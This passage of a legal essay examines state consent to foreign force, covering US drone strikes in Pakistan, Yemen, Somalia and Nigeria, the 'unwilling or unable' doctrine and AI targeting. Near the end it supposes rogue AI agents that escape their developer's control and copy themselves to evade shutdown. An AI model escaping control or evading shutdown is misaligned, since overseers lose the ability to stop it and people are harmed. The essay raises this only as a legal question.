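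Domestic remedies have had mixed results. In 2009, Italian courts convicted 23 Americans in absentia over the Milan abduction. The Italian government invoked state secrecy to protect its own intelligence officials, and Italy's highest court quashed the convictions of their chiefs in 2014. Domestic law reached the case, but the two governments that had worked together were able to limit its effect. Deeks is probably right about the gap, but her remedy would reduce certainty more than states are likely to accept, and they have not adopted it.

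The International Law Association has not yet settled what makes a state's consent valid. Its 2022 interim report calls consent an uncontested basis for military operations abroad, but says that who may give it, how to establish it and what follows from its withdrawal need closer study. The operations it covers include drone strikes. The programme of the association's August 2026 meeting in Vienna, *The Conference*, gave its committee on the subject two sessions under a new title, "Military Action with Consent". The association plans to publish the full conference report in 2027.

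### If the software starts choosing the targets

Suppose a host state agrees in writing that an ally may fly "remotely piloted aircraft" against a named armed group in two border provinces for three years. At first an operator picks each target and fires. In the second year the ally installs new software, and the aircraft begin to identify and attack people who match a profile. The operator can stop an attack but no longer has to approve it. The aircraft look the same, and the ally does not tell the host about the change.

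The ally can reasonably argue that the old permission still holds. The host agreed to strikes on this group, in these provinces and for this period, and none of that has changed. The limits the ICJ found in the DRC's consent concerned place and purpose. Hosts do not normally expect a say over which radar an ally uses or how it trains its crews. The phrase "remotely piloted" describes how the aircraft fly, and a person on the ground still launches them. Even if the host had assumed that a human would choose the targets, the ally could argue that this was a condition, like the rent, and that breaking it does not invalidate the consent.

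The host can answer that a strike in which a person decides to kill is a different act from one in which software decides. The Commission does not treat permission for commercial aircraft to use a state's airspace as permission for military aircraft to use it. The ally would also be presuming consent, because nobody asked the host whether software could choose targets. Under the Institut's test, how targets are chosen is plausibly one of the "modalities" of the assistance.

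The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression also favours the host. It includes the use of forces stationed abroad in breach of the conditions in the host's agreement, so it is risky to treat a broken condition as a minor contractual matter. The host has its own duty to protect the lives of people in those provinces, and it may have agreed to the strikes only because a human would be answerable for each one.

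The host has the better case, though much depends on the agreement and the negotiations. If either mentions human approval of strikes, the consent does not cover the software. If the ally told the host that people would choose the targets while already planning otherwise, the consent may be invalid from the beginning because of fraud. If the agreement refers only to "aircraft" and the parties never discussed targeting, the ally would have a serious argument that the consent covers the software.

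If the host learned of the ally's software update and went on refuelling the aircraft, an observer could infer tacit consent, as the tribunal did from the gendarme's help in Marseille. But the host can't see the update from the runway, and its silence doesn't express consent to a change it doesn't know about.

Many real changes will fall between these positions. Software that plans a route or sharpens an image surely needs no new permission. Software that proposes targets for an operator to approve in a few seconds is harder, because a human formally decides but the software does most of the choosing. Successive updates could move an operation from the first kind of software to the second without any single change seeming significant enough to raise with the host state. The Commission's rule that consent must be clearly established puts the risk of this gradual change on the acting state,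 which knows what it has installed and can ask the host state.

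## Did Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia consent to US drone strikes?

The United States has used armed drones against Al Qaeda and its allies in Yemen since 2002, in Pakistan since 2004 and in Somalia since 2011. All three governments agreed to strikes for at least part of that time. Leaders in Yemen and Somalia eventually acknowledged this publicly. Pakistan's leaders agreed in private while denouncing the strikes in public. Pakistan had withdrawn any permission by 2013 at the latest, but the strikes continued.

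Human crews piloted these aircraft remotely, and people approved the strikes. The campaigns are therefore evidence about consent and not about autonomy.

US officials seldom explained whose consent they had. Harold Koh, the State Department's top lawyer, defended the strikes in a 2010 speech solely as self-defence. In 2012 President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, and the attorney general, Eric Holder, briefly mentioned consent as a legal basis. Byrne reads the use of both justifications as a sign that the US government doubted that consent alone was enough. For each country, he asks whether the host consented freely, whether those who consented were the legitimate government, and whether the particular official had the authority to consent.

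### Pakistan's private agreement

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the US drone campaign in Pakistan. All but one or two of the strikes hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a semi-autonomous region on the Afghan border.

The evidence that Pakistan consented is strongest for the early years, when General Pervez Musharraf was president. In April 2013 he admitted to CNN that he had approved some strikes. Ahmed's *Rethinking Anti-Drone Legal Strategies* quotes him as saying that he agreed "only on a few occasions", when the target was isolated and there was no chance of harming others. That October, Ben Emmerson, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, issued a report on the strikes. According to Dawn's *Strong evidence Pakistan military approved US drone strikes*, he found "strong evidence" that senior military and intelligence officers actively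 approved strikes between June 2004 and June 2008. He wrote that senior members of the government had at least acquiesced and sometimes approved.

By Musharraf's account, the permission was very narrow and would not have covered a strike on a crowded house. But he was a former ruler explaining an unpopular decision, so he had good reason to play down what he had allowed.

Musharraf left office in August 2008, and the civilian government that succeeded him seems to have continued the arrangement. US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks show the army chief, General Ashfaq Kayani, asking for more drone support in 2008, and the prime minister, Yousuf Raza Gilani, suggesting that he would protest against the strikes in parliament and then ignore them. Ahmed also cites the journalist Bob Woodward's claim that President Asif Ali Zardari told the CIA's director in November 2008 that collateral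 damage "does not worry me". Other secret documents, which the *Washington Post* published in October 2013, describe close cooperation between Pakistan and the CIA from 2007 to 2011. For part of this time, US drones flew from Shamsi, an air base in Pakistan.

Byrne concludes that this was valid consent despite its secrecy. But he argues that only the highest civilian authorities can permit foreign military force, so Kayani's requests would count for little by themselves. Sean Murphy, another international lawyer, has suggested that an army chief could consent, but Byrne finds that Murphy gives no evidence for this. Gilani's words therefore matter more than Kayani's, because a prime minister does speak for Pakistan. The problem hardly arises under Musharraf, who was head of state and, until late 2007, also head of the army.

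Byrne also considers whether Pakistan controlled the tribal areas well enough to consent to strikes there, and concludes that it did. The constitution gave the president power to make regulations for the region, which had twelve seats in parliament, and other governments treated it as part of Pakistan. He notes that Mali validly invited French forces in 2013 into a northern region that its government no longer controlled at all.

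Most US drone strikes in Pakistan came after the period for which Emmerson found "strong evidence" of consent. Ahmed reports that Obama had authorised 283 strikes there by September 2012, about six times as many as George W. Bush, who left office in January 2009. Whether Pakistan consented to most of the campaign therefore depends on what its leaders permitted in those later years.

### The monthly fax

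In September 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported how the CIA was by then obtaining Pakistan's agreement to drone strikes. About once a month it faxed a general at the Inter-Services Intelligence directorate (ISI), Pakistan's main spy agency, to outline the "flight boxes", large blocks of airspace along the border where the drones would operate. The ISI used to acknowledge the faxes but, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pakistan ‘categorically rejects’ claim that it tacitly allows US drone strikes* (2012), it had not answered one for at least 17 months. That puts the last reply in about the spring of 2011, around the time US commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without asking its government.

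Pakistan still kept other aircraft out of the boxes. US officials took its silence and the cleared airspace as tacit consent. One senior official called the policy "cowboy behaviour". Koh and other State Department lawyers thought it came close to the limit of what could count as permission, but they still considered the programme legal.

The cleared airspace is the stronger part of the US argument, because it is something Pakistan did and continued to do. The two militaries had agreed on such zones before. In March 2008, according to a US cable, Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, asked Kayani to help approve a third. But a country would also move its airliners away from drones it objected to but could not stop. A Western defence analyst with links to Pakistan's military told the Bureau that the air force was probably "turning a blind eye". Musharraf said that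 Pakistan was too weak to confront the United States over the drones.

Pakistan's silence is weaker evidence of consent because its officials were objecting in public. Officials in Islamabad had called the strikes illegal more than a dozen times in 2012 alone, and two days after the newspaper story the foreign ministry said there could be "no question of Pakistan's agreement". The ICJ did give weight to the DRC's early failure to object to Ugandan troops, but the DRC was not protesting in public at the time. Treating an unanswered fax as consent is hard to reconcile with the rule that a state may not presume consent.

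Lawfare's *Implied Consent in Drone Strikes, Congressional Briefings, Dorm Rooms, and Property Disputes*, by the US legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, tests the argument for implied consent on other cases. The CIA briefs congressional committees on covert action and treats their silence as approval, which gives members of Congress the same freedom to complain later. Squatters can gain rights over land if the owner leaves them there long enough. But nobody accepts that a student who objected loudly to sex consented because she did not manage to stop it. Wittes thought the argument would be hard to sustain for long against an explicit refusal, even an insincere one.

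Some lawyers have also argued that other governments accepted targeted killing as lawful by not protesting against it. A review of more than 900 UN debates applied the customary requirements for acquiescence and found no such tacit consent, concluding that silence about US drone attacks could not count as a legal position on them. Part of the reason is that weaker states have much to lose by accusing the United States.

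### When did Pakistan withdraw its consent?

Pakistan's objections became firmer between 2011 and 2013, and lawyers disagree about which one ended its consent.

In November 2011, Pakistan's government ordered the Americans out of Shamsi air base. The immediate cause was a deadly NATO attack on Pakistani troops, which makes the order weaker evidence about consent to drone strikes. Parliament demanded an end to the strikes in spring 2012, and Emmerson's October 2013 report treats this demand as decisive. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from air strikes, the report found that any consent had ended by April 2012 at the latest, and that side deals with the army or the ISI were not valid because only the elected government could express the state's will.

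*Pakistan's official withdrawal of consent for drone strikes* (Lewis 2013), a post by a US law professor, gives a later date for the withdrawal, 8 June 2013, when the foreign ministry summoned the senior US diplomat in Islamabad, Richard Hoagland. The ministry handed him a written protest that called the strikes a violation of sovereignty and stressed the importance of ending them immediately. Lewis argues that parliament's resolutions did not withdraw consent, because parliament does not conduct foreign relations and had not addressed the resolutions to a US representative. Readers replied that Pakistan had summoned US ambassadors over drones in 2011, and that in June 2012 it had told Hoagland himself that the strikes were unlawful and violated its sovereignty. Lewis answered that he had not seen an earlier protest demanding an immediate end to the strikes.

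The ICJ requires no particular formalities for withdrawing consent, which supports an earlier date for Pakistan's withdrawal. The June 2012 protest came from the right ministry, went to the right person and left little doubt about Pakistan's position. But Gilani had already told the Americans that his protests were for show, and a government that has done this may not be believed when it later protests sincerely. Nawaz Sharif, who became prime minister in June 2013, is not known to have given any such assurance. Byrne dates the withdrawal to 2013 and finds nothing to suggest that the new government secretly continued to consent.

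Emmerson had visited Islamabad in March 2013, before Sharif took office. In a statement printed in Scoop's *Human rights and counter-terrorism in Pakistan* (2013), he said that Pakistan did not consent and that the campaign therefore violated its sovereignty. He was describing the government's position at that time, so the statement does not contradict his later finding about 2004 to 2008. Pakistan's Mission to the UN went much further, claiming that the government had given "no explicit or implicit consent, approval or acquiescence" at all. The cables and Musharraf's admission make that very hard to believe.

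Using data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Byrne counts at least 38 US drone strikes in Pakistan between its withdrawal of consent in 2013 and September 2015. He concludes that those strikes need a justification in self-defence. The United States claims a right to act in self-defence where a host state is unwilling or unable to deal with a threat.

### The Peshawar judgment

In May 2013 the High Court in Peshawar ruled on four petitions about US drone strikes. One came from Noor Khan, whose father, Malik Daud Khan, had died in a strike in North Waziristan on 17 March 2011. The petitioners sued Pakistan's own government, asking the court to make it assert the country's sovereignty, protect its citizens' lives by force if necessary, and go to the UN Security Council. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *A Court in Pakistan Addresses U.S. Drone Attacks*, no Pakistani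 court had ruled on the legality of the strikes before.

In Peshawar High Court (2013), Chief Justice Dost Muhammad Khan recorded the US position that Musharraf had agreed to the strikes orally, but found that neither government had anything in writing to support it. He held that the strikes were war crimes and violated Pakistan's sovereignty, and that the United States had to compensate the victims' families in dollars. He ordered the Pakistani government to warn the United States and, if that failed, to shoot the drones down. He also ordered it to seek a UN resolution and ask for a war crimes tribunal. If the United States ignored a UN resolution, Pakistan had to cut all ties and refuse it logistical help.

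The judgment is more convincing as a protest than as a statement of the law. It holds that a state may strike an enemy in another country only with that country's written consent and the Security Council's approval. International law does not require consent to be in writing, and a state that has the host's consent does not need the Security Council's approval. Secret papers on Pakistan's cooperation with the CIA, which came out five months later, also cast doubt on the court's factual finding.

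The chief justice may not have thought that consent would settle the matter. *Ex-Pakistani President Musharraf's Authority Shot Down (Not by a Drone)* (Singh, 2013) reports that he said a month before the ruling that the strikes were illegal whether or not elected officials had agreed to them. His view is reasonable where the right to life is concerned, since a host state's permission cannot cancel its citizens' rights.

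Pakistan did not shoot down any US drones or cut its ties with Washington. It did formally protest on 8 June, less than a month after the ruling, though the new prime minister had opposed the strikes before the court ruled.

### How many people died in Pakistan?

Counts of the dead vary widely, and counts of civilians vary even more. Millennium Post's *Evidence suggests Pak approved drone strikes, says UN report* sets out the figures that Pakistan's foreign ministry gave Emmerson in March 2013. *World Unites against Drones*, from the Islamabad research centre CRSS, gives the Bureau's range for October 2013. Ahmed reports the estimate of the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank.

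| Who counted | Period | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 2004 to 2013 | No public total | "Single digits" in a typical year |
| New America Foundation | 2004 to about 2013 | 1,963 to 3,293 | At least 261 |
| Pakistan's foreign ministry | 2004 to March 2013 | About 2,200 in at least 330 strikes | At least 400, with about 200 more "probable non-combatants" |
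| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 2004 to October 2013 | 2,525 to 3,613 | 407 to 926 |
| Officials in North and South Waziristan | Five years to 2012 | 1,449 local people, plus 47 foreigners in the north | All 1,449 |

Much of the gap comes from differences in who was counted as a civilian. Ahmed reports that the US government treated every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, which produces very low counts of civilian deaths. The local officials whose numbers the Peshawar court relied on seem to have made the opposite mistake, since they counted every resident as a civilian, including any who were militants. The court wrote that civilian deaths were a hundred times those of alleged militants, but its figures for North Waziristan give a ratio of about nineteen to one.

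The Bureau compiled news reports, court documents and field investigations, so its casualty ranges are wide where reports conflict. Few outsiders could enter the tribal areas to check. Pakistan's own ministries also gave different figures. In October 2013 the defence ministry told the senate that strikes since 2008 had killed 67 civilians, while the foreign ministry's figure was at least 400 since 2004. The earlier start is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since most of the strikes came after 2008. Pakistan's government had both approved strikes and denounced them, so it had reasons to publish both low and high figures.

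### Yemen

Yemen consented from the beginning. Yemeni lawyer Ishraq Al Maqtari (2021) said in a statement on the war on terror that the government approved and cooperated with the first US drone operations there, at the end of 2002.

Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, kept his consent to US strikes secret. In December 2009 his government claimed responsibility for a US missile strike in Abyan province that had killed dozens of civilians. A few weeks later he told General David Petraeus, the US commander for the region, "We'll continue saying the bombs are ours, not yours." WikiLeaks published the cable recording this in 2010. Saleh's words are much clearer evidence of consent than anything from Pakistan, because a head of state was agreeing to continuing strikes and to a cover story.

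His successor, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, dropped the cover story and told the *Washington Post* in September 2012 that he personally approved every US drone strike in Yemen. He also praised the drones for helping to reverse Al Qaeda's gains. Byrne cites two conflicting accounts of how the approval worked. Human Rights Watch reported a general permission that Hadi had inherited from Saleh. Yemen's government told Emmerson that the United States routinely asked in advance, case by case, and did not strike when Yemen refused. Byrne argues that if approval was case by case, somebody needs to establish which official gave it each time.

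On 12 December 2013 a US drone hit a convoy travelling to a wedding. It killed at least eight civilians and injured the bride, according to Airwars. Three days later Yemen's parliament voted for a ban on drone strikes. The vote was only a recommendation to President Hadi, and the strikes continued. His approval prevailed in international law because a head of state speaks for the country abroad. The vote still shows that the consent came far more from the president than from the country's elected representatives.

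Hadi's authority became doubtful in 2015. Houthi rebels captured government buildings in the capital in January, and he resigned, fled, withdrew his resignation and asked Saudi Arabia to intervene. Byrne concludes that Hadi could still consent. The UN Security Council reaffirmed Hadi's legitimacy that April, several Gulf states called his government the legitimate authorities, and no single new government had replaced it. In addition, the US drone strikes that Byrne examined targeted Al Qaeda, not the Houthis, so they were unlikely to decide who ruled Yemen. This matters because many lawyers hold that no foreign state may take sides by invitation once a country is in full civil war. Byrne still calls consent in these conditions shaky and advises against relying on it alone.

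### Somalia

Somalia's governments have invited US strikes for nearly two decades while controlling only parts of the country. In January 2007, after US air strikes by crewed aircraft, President Abdullahi Yusuf Ahmed said the United States had "a right to bombard" suspects in the 1998 attacks on its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. His transitional government, formed in 2004, did not establish itself in the capital, Mogadishu, until 2007. In June 2011, the month of the first reported drone strike in Somalia, his successor's defence minister welcomed such strikes against Al-Shabab, the country's main Islamist armed group.

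Byrne admits that Ahmed's remark does not meet the International Law Commission's standard of clearly established consent, and that the transitional government had almost no control. He still finds the government's consent valid, because other states recognised it and its many rivals offered no single alternative. The federal government that replaced it in 2012 had wider recognition, and President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud supported US drone strikes in 2013.

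Mohamud's 2013 statement referred to foreign fighters, so Byrne argues that strikes on Somalis would exceed the invitation. Most members of Al-Shabab are Somali, so this limit would have mattered a great deal if the United States had observed it. But the Somali government showed little sign of wanting the limit. After a strike on an Al-Shabab commander in January 2014, the government's spokesman said that the United States had informed it beforehand, and he seemed pleased with the result. Being told about a strike does not amount to permitting it, but a government that welcomes the strike afterwards gives up its grounds for complaint.

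Mohamud returned to office in 2022. The campaign grew sharply in 2025, when US forces carried out more than a hundred air strikes in Somalia, and it continued in 2026. US Africa Command, which runs US military operations on the continent, regularly says it coordinates these strikes with the federal government. Many of them hit an Islamic State group in the mountains of Puntland, a northern region whose leaders stopped recognising the federal government's authority in 2024. Puntland's leaders had little reason to object to the strikes, because their own forces were fighting the same group.

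In March 2025 Mohamud offered the United States control of air bases and ports, including Berbera. His government could not have handed over Berbera, which is in Somaliland, a region that has governed itself since 1991. Byrne's argument that the government had legal authority over the whole country relied partly on no other state having recognised a breakaway region, but Israel recognised Somaliland in December 2025. One recognition probably does not remove Mogadishu's power to consent, but it weakens Byrne's argument, which already depended more on recognition than on control.

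### Nigeria, December 2025

On 25 December 2025 the United States struck Islamic State targets in Sokoto, in north-western Nigeria. US Africa Command said it acted at the request of the Nigerian authorities. Nigeria's foreign minister said that President Bola Tinubu had approved the operation and that Nigeria had supplied intelligence. US officials said the strikes used missiles from a warship, while Nigeria's information minister said they used munitions from drones.

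On its face, Nigeria's consent is the clearest of the four countries'. The president and foreign minister of a recognised government confirmed it publicly within a day, without any need for leaks. But they may not have given it freely. In early November, President Trump had threatened to stop aid and send in US forces "guns-a-blazing" if Nigeria went on allowing the killing of Christians. If that threat of force secured Nigeria's agreement, the consent was invalid.

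The threat alone does not prove coercion. Nigeria had been fighting these groups for years and had its own reasons to accept help, and its ministers presented the strike as a joint operation. Proof would probably have to come from Nigerian officials, who would be admitting that they had yielded to pressure. Coerced consent between allies is therefore very hard to establish, even when the threat was public.

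### The case for quiet cooperation

A weak government may have good reasons to accept a stronger state's help quietly. It may want to defeat an armed group it cannot reach, but know that open approval would bring down the cabinet or provoke attacks on its officials. Pakistan's foreign minister, Hina Rabbani Khar, said in September 2012 that her government might not disagree with what the drones were trying to achieve, but she objected to the United States acting unilaterally. In Yemen, US air strikes helped government and local forces retake parts of the south from Al Qaeda's allies in June 2012.

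Quiet consent also gives the host a say. Yemen's government claimed that it could refuse a strike, which would have given it far more say than if the United States had relied on self-defence and asked nobody. Murphy argues that secrecy does no legal harm, because the acting state can produce evidence of consent in court if a dispute arises. Byrne agrees that consent need not be public, but he thinks Murphy's argument is too speculative to support strikes that the host publicly condemns.

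Arnulf Lorca, another legal scholar Byrne discusses, goes further. He proposes that when a government is too weak to agree or object, the law should imply its consent, subject to strict conditions. The acting state would have to involve the host and affected communities in choosing targets, pay into a fund for the families of civilians killed, and accept liability for civilian harm without proof of fault. Those conditions are better than anything Pakistan obtained. But Byrne objects that the proposal takes the decision away from the weaker state, and under it Pakistan's 2013 refusal might not have counted.

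### Who answered for the strikes?

Deniable consent made it hard for relatives to find anyone to sue. In the United States, civil liberties groups sued for documents and over the deaths of three US citizens in Yemen, and a federal judge dismissed the case about the deaths in 2014. In Britain, Noor Khan sued the government over alleged intelligence help for the strikes (Common Dreams, 2014), but the courts declined to rule because they would have had to judge US conduct. Yemeni relatives sued Germany over the US base at Ramstein and lost in its Constitutional Court in 2025. In Pakistan, three people sued John Rizzo, a former CIA lawyer who had told *Newsweek* that he approved strikes.

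Ahmed argues that campaigners had neglected the host governments. He wanted lawyers to use Pakistan's constitutional right to information to find out whether the government had consented, on what terms and under what domestic authority. Victims could claim compensation from Pakistan if it had consented, and the case against the United States would be stronger if it had not. The Peshawar petitioners sued Pakistan and asked it to resist the strikes, but did not ask it to disclose its part in them. A suit for this information might have forced the government to choose between its public and private positions.

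Secrecy also hindered investigators. Emmerson examined 37 strikes in several countries and presented the results to the UN Human Rights Council in *Statement by Ben Emmerson, Special Rapporteur* (2014). He called for public inquiries into reports of civilian deaths. But the White House and CIA treated Pakistan's consent as classified, and he could not compel either government to produce its records. A host state still has a duty to investigate after it consents. Philip Alston, a former UN rapporteur on executions, argues that a consenting state should seek prosecutions and compensation if a strike breaks human rights law or the laws of war. Doing so will be awkward for a government that denies any part in the strikes.

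Compensation was rare and followed no rule. After the wedding convoy strike, Yemeni officials gave the families cash and rifles. The United States did not pay the families that the Peshawar court said it had to compensate. It did pay more than a million euros to the relatives of Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker killed by a US strike in Pakistan in 2015 while Al Qaeda held him hostage. Italy could press Washington in public without having to explain whether it had agreed to the strike.

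Secret consent also gave hosts little control over the strikes. *Drones*, a study by the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, found that Pakistan's military was less interested in stopping the strikes than in choosing the targets, partly to punish its enemies and allegedly to protect friendly militants. By 2012 no Pakistani official had any say in the bombing, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. A government cannot easily complain in public that a strike went beyond a permission it denies giving, so Pakistan could not have enforced Musharraf's restriction to isolated targets even if the CIA had accepted it.

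Pakistan's right to withdraw consent was equally hard to use. Wittes noted that if Pakistan had acted to stop the strikes, the United States would probably have taken that as proof that Pakistan would not deal with the militants, and continued the strikes on grounds of self-defence. The 2013 refusal changed the legal justification for the strikes but did not end them.

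## May a state act without consent when the host cannot or will not act?

Once Pakistan had refused consent, the United States needed another legal basis for its strikes there, and international law offers few. The UN Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto the resolution. A state acting on its own authority can plead self-defence, necessity or countermeasures, but of these only self-defence can justify military force.

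### Self-defence, necessity and countermeasures

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force against other states. Article 51 preserves each state's "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defending state must report its actions to the Council immediately. Customary law adds that the force must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work, and proportionate to the need for defence. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, so a border skirmish does not entitle a state to use force in self-defence.

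Necessity is also the name of a separate plea for emergencies. Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and a state that helped to cause the emergency cannot use the plea. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil after other methods had failed, and no state protested. The plea usually fails. When Hungary used it to defend abandoning a dam project on the Danube, the ICJ found in 1997 that the environmental dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. Since nothing can excuse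 the breach of a peremptory norm, most lawyers conclude that necessity cannot justify an attack on another state.

Countermeasures are for a state that another state has already wronged. The injured state may break an obligation it owes the wrongdoer, for instance by suspending a trade agreement, to make the wrongdoer comply. The International Law Commission's conditions include first demanding compliance and offering to negotiate, unless the injured state must act urgently to protect its rights. Its measures must also be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible and free of force, and must end when the other state complies.

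### The "unwilling or unable" argument

Armed groups often attack one country from another whose government did not send them. The "unwilling or unable" argument extends self-defence to this situation:

1. A non-state group based in the host state has carried out an armed attack on the acting state, or is about to.
2. The host state is unwilling or unable to stop the group.
3. Force against the group on the host's territory is necessary to stop the attacks, and the acting state uses no more than it needs.
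4. The acting state may therefore use that force without the host's consent.

The idea comes from the law of neutrality. Under rules that states wrote down at The Hague in 1907, a neutral country had to keep warring armies from using its territory. If it did not, an army's enemy could attack it there. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, a 2023 article by the law student Terranova, follows Ashley Deeks in tracing the modern argument to neutrality law.

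Terranova also collects early uses of the argument. Israel used it in 1981 to justify its attacks on the Palestine Liberation Organization in Lebanon, and Turkey used it in 1996 to justify its operations against Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, where Baghdad had lost control. South Africa's foreign minister wrote to the Security Council in April 1980 to defend "protective action" against Namibian independence fighters in Zambia, and the Council condemned South Africa the next day.

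The argument became prominent in 2014, when the United States began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria. Iraq had asked for help against attacks launched from Syria, and Washington told the UN that the Syrian government could not and would not deal with the group itself. Australia, Canada and Turkey made similar statements, and Britain later endorsed the test in general terms. Germany and Belgium made the more cautious argument that Syria had lost effective control of the area the group held, which is easier for outsiders to verify than a government's willingness to act.

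Syria, Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador rejected the argument, and Mexico and Brazil have criticised it at the UN. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 member states, opposes any reinterpretation of Article 51. Russia threatened in 2002 to strike Chechen fighters in Georgia if Georgia could not control them, but in 2014 it objected to the US strikes in Syria because the Syrian government had not agreed.

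### The objections

Opponents begin with the Charter, but Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the armed attack, and supporters note that the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence the day after Al Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004, though, the ICJ described the right as one that arises when one state attacks another. In the Congo case a year later, it left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Two of its judges, Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma, thought it should have ruled that a state may.

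Even if an armed group can commit an armed attack, a strike against the group hits the territory of a country that has attacked nobody, and Article 2(4) protects that territory. Supporters of acting without consent reply that a government's right to keep others out cannot oblige its neighbours to tolerate attacks it does not stop. This reply is strong when the attacks are continuing and the host does nothing, but much weaker when the host is trying to stop them and the acting state considers its efforts too slow.

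In practice, the acting state judges whether the host is unwilling or unable to act, often on secret intelligence. Terranova lists the signs lawyers look for: whether the host has tried to prevent attacks, how it responded to earlier ones, how often they recur, its general record of obeying international law, and whether it has the resources to act. Deeks would also have the acting state ask the host to deal with the threat and give it reasonable time to do so. Nobody can enforce these criteria beforehand, and the acting state reports to the Security Council after the strike.

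The states that invoke the argument are mostly strong, and the hosts are mostly weak. Some of the September 2001 hijackers had planned their attack in Hamburg, but nobody proposed bombing Hamburg. Supporters can reply that German police were willing and able to act, so the test was not met. But this also shows that whether a state counts as "unable" depends largely on its wealth and the quality of its police. Critics of the doctrine have nonetheless come to see some value in it. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* contrasts the doctrine with more recent US practice, which it accuses of dropping even the pretence of legal compliance. A government that claims a host is unwilling or unable at least has to give reasons that others can check.

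Terranova expects AI to make the inequality worse, because armed groups will be able to mount attacks with less money and fewer people, and the least developed countries will be the worst placed to stop them. More governments would then count as "unable" and lose their protection against foreign force. She mainly proposes deleting "unable", so that only an unwilling host could lose that protection. She also suggests regulating AI more strictly and investing in defences against it.

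Her proposal would change less than it appears to. A host that is willing but too weak can usually invite help, and the acting state then has consent and does not need the doctrine. If the host refuses the help, the acting state will call it unwilling. Deleting "unable" would still be useful, because it would force the acting state to offer help before it attacks.

### Harmful agents on foreign servers

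Suppose a criminal group runs AI agents on rented servers in one country, the agents are disabling hospital systems in another, and the host government refuses to shut them down. Lawyers have begun to ask whether the victim state could respond with force. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (2026), a blog post by Future of Citizenship, raises this question explicitly for "rogue AI".

Under the "unwilling or unable" argument, the victim state would first have to show that it had suffered an armed attack. Terranova counts a digital operation as an armed attack if it kills or seriously injures people or causes significant damage to property. Agents that caused many deaths in hospitals might meet that standard, but nothing that OpenAI's agents did in 2026 came close to it.

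If the agents have escaped their developer's control, there may be no group behind them, but the doctrine assumes attackers with a purpose. In its 2003 judgment on US attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the ICJ looked for evidence that Iran had specifically meant to hit US ships. Whether an armed attack always requires intent is still disputed, and a runaway program would be a hard case for settling the question.

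The victim would also struggle to show that bombing the servers was necessary. Agents can copy themselves or move to other machines, so destroying one building may achieve nothing, and force that achieves nothing is not necessary. Bombing would also affect everyone else who uses the building. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), which discusses the attacks on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, notes that a fire at one data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages. Some banks in the Emirates reported outages after the attacks there. *Clouds of war*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, raises the position of the civilian engineers who work in data centres.

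A remote operation to disable the agents is more realistic, and its legal justification depends on why the host has not acted. A government that knows about the agents and could stop them but refuses is probably breaching its due diligence duty, although some states doubt that this duty is binding in cyberspace. The victim state could then justify the operation as a countermeasure. A government that has tried and failed has broken no rule, so countermeasures against it are unavailable, and the victim would have to plead necessity. Stolen passwords would not be enough for that plea, but the Dutch government said in 2019 that necessity might apply if almost the whole internet became inaccessible or financial markets suffered severe shocks.

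The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that a 2025 Japanese law lets police infiltrate and neutralise hostile servers before they do harm, in situations short of an armed attack. The military deals with particularly sophisticated threats. The law covers foreign servers used as staging grounds and will take effect in 2027, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*. A Japanese statute cannot authorise a breach of another country's rights. Part of Japan's answer, as Lawfare explains, is that many such operations would not be a breach under its view of sovereignty.

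Some strategists would go much further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that rival powers deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to disable the projects, first through covert sabotage, then through cyberattacks and possibly physical strikes. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and makes a strategic case for it rather than a legal one. A data centre that might one day produce a dangerous system has not attacked anyone, so striking it would be preventive war unless an attack were imminent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the threats could escalate, even to nuclear war, if projects were so well defended that missiles were the only credible option.

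Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence want any threat of force to be backed by a treaty. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* accepts that member states may have to use force against a country determined to press ahead. A treaty would make enforcement among its members easier, since they could consent in advance to inspections. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) looks to the International Criminal Court for lessons about enforcing such a treaty. But a treaty cannot remove the rights of countries that never joined it. To use force against them, its members would still need Security Council authorisation or a genuine claim of self-defence.

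### When an automated defence is wrong

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe automated self-defence as one of two ways AI may enter decisions to go to war. Such a system could detect an attack and fire back across a border before anyone looked at the evidence. If no attack was under way, the state that deployed it would have used force abroad without consent or a real case for self-defence.

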